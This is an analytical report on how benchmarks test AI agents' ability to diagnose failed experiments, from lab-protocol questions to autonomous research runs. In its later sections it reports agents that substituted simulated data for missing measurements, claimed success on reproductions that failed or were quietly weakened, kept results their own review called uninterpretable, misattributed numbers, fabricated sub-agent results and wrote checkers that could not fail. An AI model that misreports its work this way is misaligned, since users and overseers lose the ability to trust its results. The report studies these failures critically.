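The models did comparatively well on tasks that required reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion. They did worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider most likely or best. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that this weakness may explain the results on troubleshooting and adaptation. In Bayesian terms, the models were better at using evidence than at supplying the starting probabilities, which come from experience. If they are right, the models lack a kind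 of knowledge, and a low troubleshooting score does not prove that their reasoning is weak.

Singhal describes errors of both kinds. Some models missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment, which people mostly learn about at the bench. Others treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, so they had the relevant fact but failed to use it.

Sivakumar and colleagues also had each model attempt every task ten times. If someone who knew the rubric kept only the best of the ten answers, Claude Opus 5's average would rise from 59.2% to 75.3%, so the model can often produce a better answer than its first. A scientist has no rubric and would have to choose among the ten explanations by running tests, which the benchmark does not allow.

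### The steps that the questions leave out

This report defines diagnosis as the steps from noticing a problem to confirming a repair. The table compares those steps with what earns marks in the two main kinds of troubleshooting question.

| Step | ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench | Troubleshooting tasks in BenchBench-Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | The question says so | The task says so |
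| List possible causes | Useful, but the key has one intended fault | The rubric can reward several |
| Weigh causes against evidence | Yes, with evidence that the writer selected | Yes, with evidence that the writer selected |
| Choose a test | No marks | Can earn marks |
| Learn from its result | Impossible | Impossible |
| Repair and confirm | A fix in words | A fix in words |

Every question states that the protocol failed, so a model that suspects errors everywhere isn't penalized. Two benchmarks from October 2026 omit that statement. In *BioPRM* (2026), the model has to say whether a protocol contains any substantive error and whether a particular step is correct, so an over-suspicious model loses marks on sound protocols and steps. *LabCompiler* (2026) criticises ProtocolQA's multiple-choice format and has the model repair a flawed protocol without answer options, while leaving the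 sound parts alone. Some of the flaws in these protocols are accidental mistakes by teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition, that experts later identified.

Both tests come closer to measuring the vigilance a laboratory needs, but they start from a written procedure, with no bad result to explain. The task is to find errors before anyone runs the experiment, which is useful but overlaps only partly with diagnosis. The same fault can be easy to spot in a text and hard to infer from a blank gel, or the other way round.

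Question writers also select the evidence. They include the protocol, the result and whatever else seems relevant, and have to make sure that a reader can find the planted fault. This favours faults that show in the text, such as a changed temperature. A protocol would not show a badly calibrated pipette, an enzyme left out overnight or two swapped tubes, because a scientist who made such a mistake without noticing would write down the correct procedure. Question writers can hint at these faults through the result, but too weak a hint makes the question unfair, and a strong one supplies much of the diagnosis.

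ProtocolQA2 adds an instruction to return only one important error, because models tend to suggest several changes. Without this limit, a model that named five steps at random in a 20-step protocol would include the faulty one a quarter of the time. But a careful troubleshooter should often give several causes, because the evidence doesn't yet distinguish between them. In the earlier PCR example, a model would get no credit for proposing the most informative control reaction if the expected answer were "bad template".

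These choices reduce diagnosis to a single judgement about which fault best fits a description. A model that made this judgement badly would be a poor troubleshooter. A good score is evidence that a model can make it well, but much weaker evidence that the model would choose an informative test or revise its diagnosis when the first fix failed.

### Can recall explain scores above the experts'?

A defender of these tests can point out that the TroubleshootingBench protocols were not online, so no model could have memorised them or looked them up. The experts whom the best models now outscore have doctorates and plenty of textbook knowledge. The defender might add that if recall were enough, these experts should have scored higher than 36%.

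This is a good reply to the claim that models just repeat a stored answer. OpenAI's precautions also strengthen the reply for the public questions. When it tested models with web access on ProtocolQA in 2025, it blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag signs of cheating and checked the flagged runs by hand. The improvement since August 2025 on questions that OpenAI wrote to be uncontaminated is also hard to attribute to leaked answers, although only the company's staff can check this.

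The reply is weaker against a broader kind of recall. An unpublished protocol still consists mostly of standard techniques, and much published advice explains how those techniques fail. A model can therefore know that a certain mistake usually causes a low yield without having seen the protocol. It has also read about virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, whereas an expert typically knows one or two of these fields well. OpenAI does not say whether its twelve experts answered questions only in their own specialities. If they did not, the models may be outscoring them because they know about more fields.

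Broad knowledge is useful in a laboratory, and experts also diagnose many failures by remembering similar ones. This makes retrieval hard to separate from reasoning here, and a model that connects a general fact to an unfamiliar procedure has done some of both. Success on questions where the usual explanation is wrong, and only a detail of the results reveals this, would suggest more than broad knowledge. OpenAI reports a single score for the whole test, which doesn't separate those questions from the ones where the usual explanation is right.

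SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 is a reason not to treat high scores on written questions as a measure of wider competence. Either the released model or a less restricted version achieved the highest scores to date on several of SecureBio's expert-level biology tests, including 53.5% on virology, but SecureBio also reported important limitations in judgement, communication and decisions involving risk. A written question about a failed protocol requires little of these skills, because the writer has already decided that the failure is worth investigating and chosen the relevant facts.

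## How do agents do on raw data from real experiments?

An agent given raw data has to find out for itself whether the experiment worked. Suppose a student photographs a gel, a slab that sorts DNA fragments by length so that each sample appears as a column of bands. The column for a control reaction with no DNA template contains a faint band. A written troubleshooting question would mention that band, so the reader would know it mattered, but in the photograph it is one of dozens of bands. The agent has to spot it, know that the column should be empty, and conclude that something contaminated the reaction, so the bands in the student's own samples may be contamination too.

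An agent makes a perception error here if it misses the faint band or places it in the wrong column. If it sees the band but doesn't know that the column should be empty, it lacks knowledge. If it sees the band, knows the column should be empty and still trusts the samples, it makes an inference error. All three can produce the same wrong answer. The difference matters because an agent that can't see the bands may still be good at diagnosis, in which case better vision would solve most of the problem.

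Small perception errors can also give a low score to an agent that reasons well. If a question depends on 14 bands and an agent reads each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will read all of them correctly only 0.95<sup>14</sup> ≈ 49% of the time. It would then score about 50% even if it reasoned perfectly.

### Gels and colony plates in BioBasicsBench

In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks drawn from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the agent gets gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. It has to read the data, find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. The benchmark therefore tests some of the alertness to errors that written questions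 leave out. But not every task involves a failed experiment, since an agent may have to count colonies when nothing has gone wrong.

GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points at a setting that allows long reasoning, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that wide across 100 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

One of Astra's mistakes involved colony PCR, which biologists use to check whether bacteria have taken up a gene correctly. They copy the relevant stretch of DNA from several colonies and run the copies on a gel, which separates them into bands by length. The bands show which colonies carry the right construct. Astra correctly told two band patterns apart, but it matched them to the wrong experiments and so chose the wrong colony.

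Astra evidently saw the bands well enough to sort them, but it may have misread the column labels, which would still be a perception error. It may also not have known what lengths to expect from each experiment, or have known them and mixed them up. The outcome alone doesn't show which of these happened. In a laboratory, someone might grow the chosen colony and find out weeks later that the cells don't make the intended protein. They would then have to diagnose an experimental failure caused by the agent's mistake.

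In another task, Astra missed some colonies on a plate and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% above the reference count. This perception error may do little harm, because plates with about 70 colonies vary by roughly 12% by chance (1/√70) even with perfect technique, and biologists allow for that. Choosing the wrong colony is much worse, because it wastes all the work that follows.

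DeepTech also reports OpenAI's caution that a higher score does not make the model a reliable judge in the laboratory. OpenAI sees room for improvement in reading images, but also in checking controls and applying the context of the experiment, which are not mainly visual tasks.

### How many errors come from misreading the image?

In *VIALS* (2026), Lau, Udumulla and colleagues at the company Handshake AI tried to measure the share of errors that come from reading laboratory images. They collected 161 questions about gels, colony plates, cell-sorting plots, DNA construct maps and similar images. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists answered them independently as a check. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5%.

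The team then had a language model assign one main cause of failure to each task that a model had got wrong at least once. The table groups the causes and gives the range across models.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Miscounting, reading the wrong value or feature, overlooking evidence, or misunderstanding the type of display | 83–93% |
| Faulty calculation after reading the right values | 3.8–10.7% |
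| Applying the wrong scientific principle | 2.3–6.4% |
| Inventing a finding | At most 4.3% |

At face value, this means the models mostly need to get better at reading images. The best models answered fewer than 17% of the questions correctly in all three attempts, and this inconsistency fits that explanation. The plates and cell images were especially hard, and the top score on them was 21.7%.

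But missing knowledge probably accounts for a good deal of the 83–93%. Someone who has never used a cell sorter may misread its plots because they don't know what the boxes on them mean, and the classification would count that as a reading error. Lau and colleagues attribute the errors to limits in domain knowledge as well as in visual reasoning. Also, once a model has misread a gel, its answer reveals little about whether it would have reasoned well from a correct reading.

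In any case, the questions require little diagnosis, so the test would record few diagnostic errors even if models were bad at it. In one published example, the model must find the difference between the largest and smallest yield of a type of immune cell, after correcting for background. This requires reading several plots and doing some arithmetic, but not judging whether the staining worked. A more direct check would be to replace each image with a correct written description and ask the same question. Any remaining errors would be due to knowledge or inference.

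The models in this study received only the images and the question. A research agent can often do better by using software to count or outline cells. *BIABench* (2026), which has 16 image-analysis tasks based on published biological studies, lets the agent choose its own tools. The agent's own ability to read images then matters less, but it still has to notice when the software has outlined the wrong things.

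### Raw data from published studies

SciWorkBench gives agents this kind of freedom. Zhang and colleagues accepted 98 of 647 candidate tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and gave each agent the data files and a computing environment. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, averaged 57.4 points, and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness averaged 57.3. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the answers without being told which model had written them, but it might still have favored work that resembled its own.

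Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tasks contain a failed experiment. Tasks based on peer-reviewed papers probably contain few, because published experiments have usually worked. The files do contain noise, background signal and poor-quality samples, such as the broken blood cells described earlier. Cleaning such data takes judgement, but it is an easier test than dealing with an experiment that produced nothing usable.

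A task on raw data may require little suspicion of the data. In the ruthenium-catalyst item, an agent can get full marks for auditing the data without questioning any of the measurements. Of the 20 points for the audit, 18 are for confirming that files match their checksums and reporting how many worksheets, curves and other pieces of data there are. The other two are for describing where the data came from. The agent can also answer that the data are too flawed to compare the five explanations, which is a sensible option to offer, but the files are intact and the rubric requires an explanation.

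The paper describes ten cases of agent failure in more detail. Zhang and colleagues attribute five mainly to poor self-correction, three to a mismatch between what the agent knew and what it did, and two to poorly combining different kinds of evidence. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the counts don't estimate how common each problem is.

In one case, the agent was supposed to measure proteins from human and microbial cells using mass spectrometry. It found that the raw instrument files were unavailable, then produced a simulated analysis from protein sequences and annotation tables. The agent had the relevant conceptual knowledge, but it wrongly treated made-up data as a substitute for the measurements.

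Another agent was simulating a chemical reaction and varied several settings to check that the result didn't depend on them. The answers were almost identical, but that may be because the settings weren't affecting the calculation as they should. If so, the check could hardly have failed. Trusting it would be the same mistake as a biologist trusting a control that would look normal even if the experiment hadn't worked.

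Vision mattered more when agents measured particles in electron-microscope images. One agent noticed that its software was splitting long particles into pieces and adjusted the method, a small but real diagnosis of a problem in its own analysis. In other runs on nanoparticles, some agents estimated sizes by eye when they should have measured them with the software. Others relied on brightness alone and counted background structures as particles, an error they could have avoided by looking at the image. Better vision alone would not have been enough for either group, because the agents also had to know when to trust what they saw and when to trust the software.

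These cases suggest more trouble with inference than the VIALS results do, perhaps because the agents had tools and much longer tasks. But scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47.0 in Claude Code and 32.9 in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.1 in Claude Code and 37.6 in Codex. Each model had the same knowledge and ability to read images in both harnesses, so a low score on raw data can also reflect a poor fit between the model and the harness.

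### Tasks with files in LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, has 750 tasks by 173 scientists. A model can browse the web but gives only one answer, and it passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the rubric points. Liu and colleagues report that the best model, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks. It passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with attached files or web links.

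That 17-point fall is often a sign of trouble with files, but it doesn't measure how well the model reads images, because the attachments include spreadsheets, papers and DNA sequences as well as images. The groups with and without files also contain different tasks, so those with files may be harder or more often require an exact answer. GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of tasks that called for a number and 24.0% of those that called for a sequence or chemical structure. OpenAI acknowledges that stricter marking may explain some of that weakness. Still, its analysis found that models had trouble extracting and using information from complex figures and large sequence files, so reading the files is probably part of the problem.

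Troubleshooting has no separate score. Liu and colleagues group it with quality control, feasibility, planning and the risks of moving a treatment towards patients, in a category called "validation and operations". In its launch announcement, OpenAI described design and analysis tasks, with pass rates of about 30%, as among the hardest, and communication and clinical translation as the strongest areas. Validation and operations is in neither group, so its pass rate probably lies in between. Even an exact pass rate would be weak evidence of how well agents diagnose failures, because many tasks in the category may not involve a failed experiment.

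One published task from this category does come close. It describes a study of liver biopsies from 80 patients with a fatty-liver disease and 40 healthy people. The researchers used chemical marks on DNA to estimate biological age, and concluded that the patients' livers were ageing faster. The model has to explain what is wrong with the analysis. One flaw is that the researchers applied a method developed for blood to liver tissue. Another is that they distributed patients and healthy people unevenly across the measuring chips, so a difference between chips could look like a difference between the groups.

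This is a good test of criticism, although the prompt tells the model which parts of the analysis to examine. It also requires specialised knowledge. Ten of the 68 points are for naming one method of filtering bad measurements, and 12 are for saying that the researchers should have checked one column in a reference file. A model that missed only these two details would score 46 out of 68, or 67.6%, and fail. Since the model can search the web, it might find both details there. The pass rate on such a task therefore partly depends on whether a model knows or can find what a specialist would check, even though no single document contains the answer.

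LifeSciBench gives partial credit, which helps show how often models fall just short. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind rarely or never passed but averaged at least half the points. Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including missed constraints, use of the wrong evidence and incomplete calculations. They don't say how often each occurred, so we can't tell how many of these near misses came from errors in perception, knowledge or inference.

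### Hidden faults in simulated data

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) largely removes the problem of reading images. It keeps the format of its predecessor, GeneBench, but has harder problems. All 129 problems use simulated data, so none contains a real experimental failure, though many contain a simulated one. The topics include contaminated ancient DNA, swapped positions in a map of gene activity, and an assay that reads too low when there is too much protein. Other topics, such as working out a population's history from its DNA, need not involve a failure.

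Small differences in where an analyst sets a quality threshold don't affect the result, but plausible wrong analyses miss the target by a clear margin, as in the original GeneBench. An agent that overlooks an important fault should therefore get the wrong number and score zero, the same score as an agent that sees the fault but does nothing about it.

Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. At release, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting, and its more expensive Pro version passed 31.5%. At the lowest setting, Sol passed fewer than 10%. Sol's knowledge was the same at both settings, so the extra thinking helped, though part of the gain may come from having more time to look through the data.

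Li and Ho examined what the models wrote about their reasoning and found a "gap between noticing and acting". Models often spotted a warning sign in the data and then used a method that didn't account for it. Stronger models did better mainly because they acted on the signs, not because they noticed more of them. This is the best evidence among these benchmarks that inference, as well as perception, limits the agents. Reilly and colleagues found something similar in laboratory decisions, where agents were better at interpreting evidence than at choosing what to do next.

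One of the outside reviewers, the data scientist Lex Flagel, had a slightly different impression. He thought most agents failed on discrepancies in the data, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels, because they weren't cautious enough. Both accounts could be right, since an agent may remark that a value looks odd without treating it as a reason to doubt the sample. And if an agent routinely lists a dozen possible problems, finding the real one in its notes shows little. An agent should count as having noticed the real fault only if it gives that fault more weight than the others.

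GeneBench-Pro doesn't test whether an agent can recognise when data can't be salvaged. Li and Ho made sure that every problem has one defensible answer that an agent can recover from the simulated data using established methods, so an agent can assume that the damage is repairable. With real data, the right conclusion is sometimes that the samples are ruined and someone has to repeat the experiment, as the agent with the missing mass-spectrometry files should have recognised.

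### What a newer model gained

Comparing older and newer models on the same test can help show what has improved.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBasicsBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, 43.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 66.7% | +22.9 |
| TroubleshootingBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 48.4% | +0.4 |
| GeneBench-Pro | GPT-5.5, 12.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.7% | +16.7 |
| SciWorkBench, biology | Claude Opus 4.8, 43.1 | Claude Opus 5, 51.5 | +8.4 |
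| LifeSciBench, text only | GPT-5.5, 29.9% | GPT-Rosalind, 45.1% | +15.2 |
| LifeSciBench, files or links | GPT-5.5, 21.9% | GPT-Rosalind, 28.1% | +6.2 |

In the first two rows, Astra scored 23 points higher than Sol on raw laboratory data but almost no higher on written accounts of failed protocols. If Astra were mainly better at working out causes, it should have scored higher on both. Much of its lead on raw data may therefore come from being better at reading images, handling files or using tools.

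Refusals weaken this argument somewhat, because they lowered Astra's score on the written test. Using the adjusted score of about 57% estimated earlier, Astra's gain would be about 9 points, still well below 23. Scores on the written test may also be close to the ceiling, as OpenAI suspects, which would hide an improvement in diagnosis. BioBasicsBench tests finding errors and judging evidence as well as reading images, so its overall score can't show which of these improved.

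On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind's gain over GPT-5.5 was larger on tasks with no files to read. It improved most in explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising or validating work, and hardly at all in producing exact constructs. GPT-Rosalind is a specialised model rather than the next general one, which may explain the different pattern. Reading and reasoning evidently don't have to improve together, and a weakness in one generation of models may not be the main weakness in the next.

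A large jump in pass rate can also come from a modest improvement in judgement. Suppose that a GeneBench-Pro problem requires eight independent decisions and that one wrong decision is enough to fail it. If an agent makes each decision correctly with probability *q*, its pass rate is

*q*<sup>8</sup>.

A pass rate of 12.0% then corresponds to *q* = 0.77, and 28.7% to *q* = 0.86. The pass rate more than doubled, but the agent's chance of getting any one decision wrong fell only from 23% to 14%. These are rough estimates, because real decisions are neither independent nor equally hard.

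The same arithmetic makes further rapid progress plausible, since an agent that got 95% of such decisions right would pass 66% of the problems. OpenAI predicted in June that GeneBench-Pro might be saturated by the end of 2026. The June scores on GeneBench-Pro and LifeSciBench predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents can probably do better now.

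## Do benchmarks of computational research test diagnosis?

An agent that runs experiments in code constantly encounters failures. Packages are missing, downloads fail, memory runs out, and a program that runs may still measure the wrong thing. Unlike a model answering a troubleshooting question, the agent can run another test and learn from the result. Recall often helps, but it is rarely enough to complete a whole project.

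*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to reproduce a paper on PEGASUS, a language model for summarising text that relies on extensive pretraining. The pretrained model failed to download, so the agent trained PEGASUS from scratch on 50,000 examples. The experiment then ran to the end, but a barely trained PEGASUS is a poor test of the original paper's claim. It scored 32% below one rival model and 55% below another, although the original paper had ranked it above both.

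### Crashes and silent errors

The failed download was a crash, in which something stops working, usually with an error message. The agent worked around the crash and so created a silent error, the missing pretraining. The program finished and produced plausible but misleading numbers.

Crashes are much easier to diagnose than silent errors. The error message often gives the faulty line, and a rerun, which may take only seconds, shows whether the fix worked. The agent can try one change after another until the message goes away, without understanding the cause. To catch a silent error, it first has to doubt a result that looks fine. It then needs a check such as running the program on a case with a known answer, much as a biologist uses a known standard as a control.

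Agents have become good at dealing with crashes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that their agents completed all the engineering for two research projects without human help, apart from a bug in the harness. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found and fixed the problem. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 runs, and engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the problems they recorded.

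Endpoint scoring rewards an agent for fixing crashes, since a program that never finishes usually gets no credit. A silent error that makes the result worse lowers the score, but the score doesn't show whether the agent looked for the cause. Other silent errors raise the score. For example, if some of the test data leak into the training data, measured accuracy goes up, so an agent that finds and removes the leak lowers its own score.

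### What endpoint scores leave open

Several endpoint-scored benchmarks produced very low scores when they came out. In *EXP-Bench* (2025), which drew 461 tasks from published AI papers, agents completed a full, executable experiment in about 0.5% of cases. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent running GPT-5 beat the supplied baseline in 1 of 15 runs. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents try to rediscover published findings, the best agents scored below 50 out of 100. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Even with current models, low scores would be weak evidence of poor diagnosis, because an agent can also fail by choosing a weak idea or running out of time.

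Some benchmarks remove many of the failures in advance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown* that Terminal-Bench-Science uses workflows that practising scientists have already run, and that each task comes with a reference solution and automatic tests. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) keeps only tasks whose original code gave identical results in three separate runs. This is fair, because an agent shouldn't lose marks for someone else's unstable code. But a bug that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass this filter, and an agent would then have to reproduce the wrong answer to get the mark.

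Retrieval can also be surprisingly useful on these tasks. One task in Fei and colleagues' study required the agent to learn from examples how to solve certain equations. The instructions happened to include the exact solution to one of them, *u*(*x*) = sin(π*x*). The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data, and its error was close to zero. In another run, the agent found the published paper behind its task, noted the paper's method, and then used a different one. It got full marks because its conclusion agreed in direction with the paper's. The score alone cannot show whether that conclusion came from the agent's analysis or from the paper.

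Telling such cases apart requires reading the code, logs and data that the agent leaves behind. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden faults in the work of automated research systems. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the finished paper, barely better than guessing on a balanced set, and 81.5% of the time when they also had the files from the run. However, the files are often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and records needed to check a particular run.

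### Thirty reproductions of machine-learning papers

Yu and colleagues audited 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine-learning work. Their software, ABE-Ralph, turns each paper into a list of required datasets, components, comparisons and expected results. It then guides the agent through the work and checks the outcome by comparing the numbers with the requirements, having a language model review the report, and searching the code for the required components.

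By their count, 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 (43%) passed every check. About half of the runs therefore executed robustly but failed as reproductions. The table shows the faults, and some runs had several.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 (53.3%) | The agent claimed to have tested an image generator after trying one of three required settings |
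| Silently weakened protocol | 6 (20.0%) | It trained PEGASUS without the pretrained model |
| Core method or comparison missing | 5 (16.7%) | It never ran the rival methods that an image model had to beat |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 (13.3%) | A cut-down image network beat the full one |
| Results under the wrong name | 2 (6.7%) | It wrote "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

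The worst false claim came from a run on PPO, a method for training software to act by trial and error. All nine runs on simulated robots and similar tasks failed to finish because the simulator crashed. The report still claimed success at this kind of task, based on the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart. An endpoint test that checked only the pole-balancing score would have missed the false claim.

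The reversed conclusions are closer to Duhem's problem of whether to blame the hypothesis or the conditions of the experiment. In one run, the agent trained an image model called ViT on a small dataset without the large-scale pretraining that the original paper assumed. Its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, and an older type of network did better. The agent had changed the conditions itself, so the missing pretraining was an obvious possible cause.

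The 53.3% figure is a poor measure of diagnostic skill, though. The plan for one of the reproductions allows at most 18 hours on a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and specifies a scaled-down version of the experiment. An agent could diagnose every problem correctly, still be unable to finish such work, and say so honestly. But ABE-Ralph sorts faults partly by searching for phrases such as "time budget", which might also appear in that kind of honest report. The paper also gives two different accounts of a question-answering run: in one, the agent replaced the language model with a text lookup, and in the other, the model answered from memory when its search failed. The overall pattern is believable, but the exact percentages need an independent check.

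### A forecast with a broken baseline

Fei and colleagues graded the process more thoroughly. They turned published papers into 100 tasks, 70 of them open-ended, and gave each task to eight combinations of model and harness. Each run had six stages: planning, searching the literature, running experiments, analysing results, writing a report and reviewing it. Experts read sample runs and sorted the faults into 45 patterns. Another agent then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs, with access to the code, data and logs, and found an average of 16 per run. The most common, found in 82.5% of runs, was noticing a serious flaw during the final review and delivering the report without fixing it.

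In one of these runs, the agent set out to test whether a small, interpretable model could forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems better than a deep neural network. It downloaded real energy data, split them by date so that the models could not learn from the future, and trained the network and two simpler models. In its analysis, the better of the simpler models had an error 22.4% lower than the network's, and the agent opened the abstract of its report with this figure. When it reviewed the report, it wrote that the network was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was therefore "uninterpretable", but it left the figure in the abstract.

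The agent had good reason to be suspicious, because the network explained only 7.6% of the variation in the data (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.076). Always predicting the average would give an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about zero, and the agent itself noted that such networks typically score above 0.6. Fei and colleagues say the agent could have retrained the network or added a simple comparison with almost no extra effort.

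The agent's diagnosis may also have been incomplete. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error on the same data, the winning model's own *R*<sup>2</sup> was about

1 − (1 − 0.076) × (1 − 0.224)<sup>2</sup> = 0.44,

which is also well below 0.6. The network may indeed have been broken, but something in the data or the set-up may have hurt both models. The simple comparison that the agent's review called for, a forecast that just repeats the last observed value, would have helped to find out. If that forecast did well, the data were predictable and the network was probably at fault. If it did badly too, the data would be the next thing to check. The agent noticed the problem and named a suspect, but it never ran the test.

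The 82.5% figure warrants caution. The judging agent agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs. It found 81% of the faults they had found, and they accepted 85% of the faults it reported. But Fei and colleagues are less confident about the group of patterns that includes this one, because those patterns take more judgement to identify. Their system also made the judge discuss every stage and rejected analyses that lacked depth, which may have encouraged it to find faults. The judge could then have counted a research agent's ordinary admission of a limitation as a serious flaw that the agent had failed to fix.

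Process grading can also penalise an agent for failing to guess the expected analysis. In one task on how small firms adopt digital technology, the agent compared adoption rates between firms of different sizes. The judge marked this as a fault because the source paper had measured prediction error. The agent's instructions gave the background and the unresolved question but not the paper's method or findings, so the agent may have had no way to know it should measure prediction error.

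Fei and colleagues argue that the models themselves are responsible, since the same faults appeared in all eight combinations. But no model ran in more than one harness, and every agent followed the same six-stage procedure. Requiring the agent to fix or withdraw any result it had judged uninterpretable in its own review might have prevented some of these failures, but they did not test this.

### When a null result is a failed experiment

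Kirgis and colleagues used human experts as graders in what they call shadow evaluations. Researchers who had written two unpublished papers gave an agent their research question, and later reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading AI conference. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for computing. It couldn't look up the answers, because nobody had published them. One of the agent's papers scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

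One question was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of model is receiving data that no longer resemble the data it was designed for. The agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, and spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper making that argument. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called the step from six rejected approaches to impossibility "a huge leap".

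An unsuccessful test can mean that the idea is wrong or that the test was too weak to show that it is right. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' early experiments were small and relied mainly on artificial or hand-picked data, so the second explanation was a serious possibility. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that an approach has a 50% chance of working, and that a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the test would detect a working approach only 30% of the time, a negative result leaves the probability that the approach works at

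0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 42%.

With a test that detects a working approach 90% of the time, the same negative result would lower the probability that the approach works to about 10%. An agent that drops an idea after the weaker test has learned very little about it. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the agent needed to diagnose its negative results before basing a paper on them.

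The agent did catch some silent errors. When a repeat of its experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, it checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subordinate agents made up or misrepresented results in five cases, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five. It was worse at questioning the project as a whole. Its automated reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

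This is detailed evidence from a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agent had to submit a paper and couldn't report that it had failed, which may have pushed it towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw many of the same problems, so those failures weren't peculiar to one model.

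### Why 114 papers failed an integrity check

Lee and colleagues tested newer agents on a larger set of open questions. Ten scientists, mostly from US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers and specified what each would need to show to succeed. Each of nine agents wrote a paper on every question, with no time limit and the option to resume work up to five times. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, which tests, among other things, whether the reported numbers match the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

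An agent fails a paper if it misses any one of about 18 criteria, so small error rates add up, as they do with the chained decisions in GeneBench-Pro. An agent that independently met each criterion 95% of the time would pass only about 40% of its papers. But the strict rule doesn't explain all the failures. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, the three successful agents passed 13, nine and nine papers, and the other six still passed none.

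GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them. It passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both graders judged the papers by OpenAI's agents to be the cleanest, so favouritism probably doesn't explain that ranking. But a different grader might have reported noticeably fewer than 114 failures.

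Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a sample of reported numbers back to the agents' files and found 53 that the right source did not support. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong place in the files, and six did not appear in the files at all. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong place. In one paper, the accuracy reported for the new method came from a run of the old one. Another paper reported 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but it was the number of seconds a step had taken.

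A misplaced number in computational research is like a mislabelled tube, because the measurement is real but belongs to a different sample. A program that checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would accept 87–95% of the unsupported ones. To find the mistake, an agent has to work out which run produced the number, as a biologist would check the labels after an implausible result.

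Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that every run had finished. Because the checker took its list of expected runs from the same faulty program, it reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

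In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, made substantial attempts to improve a method that was missing its targets, then stopped and reported the shortfall. Lee and colleagues count this as insufficient backtracking, but stopping there may sometimes be the right decision, because these were unsolved problems and the scientists could not be sure that every target was achievable.

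### Agents as checkers of other agents

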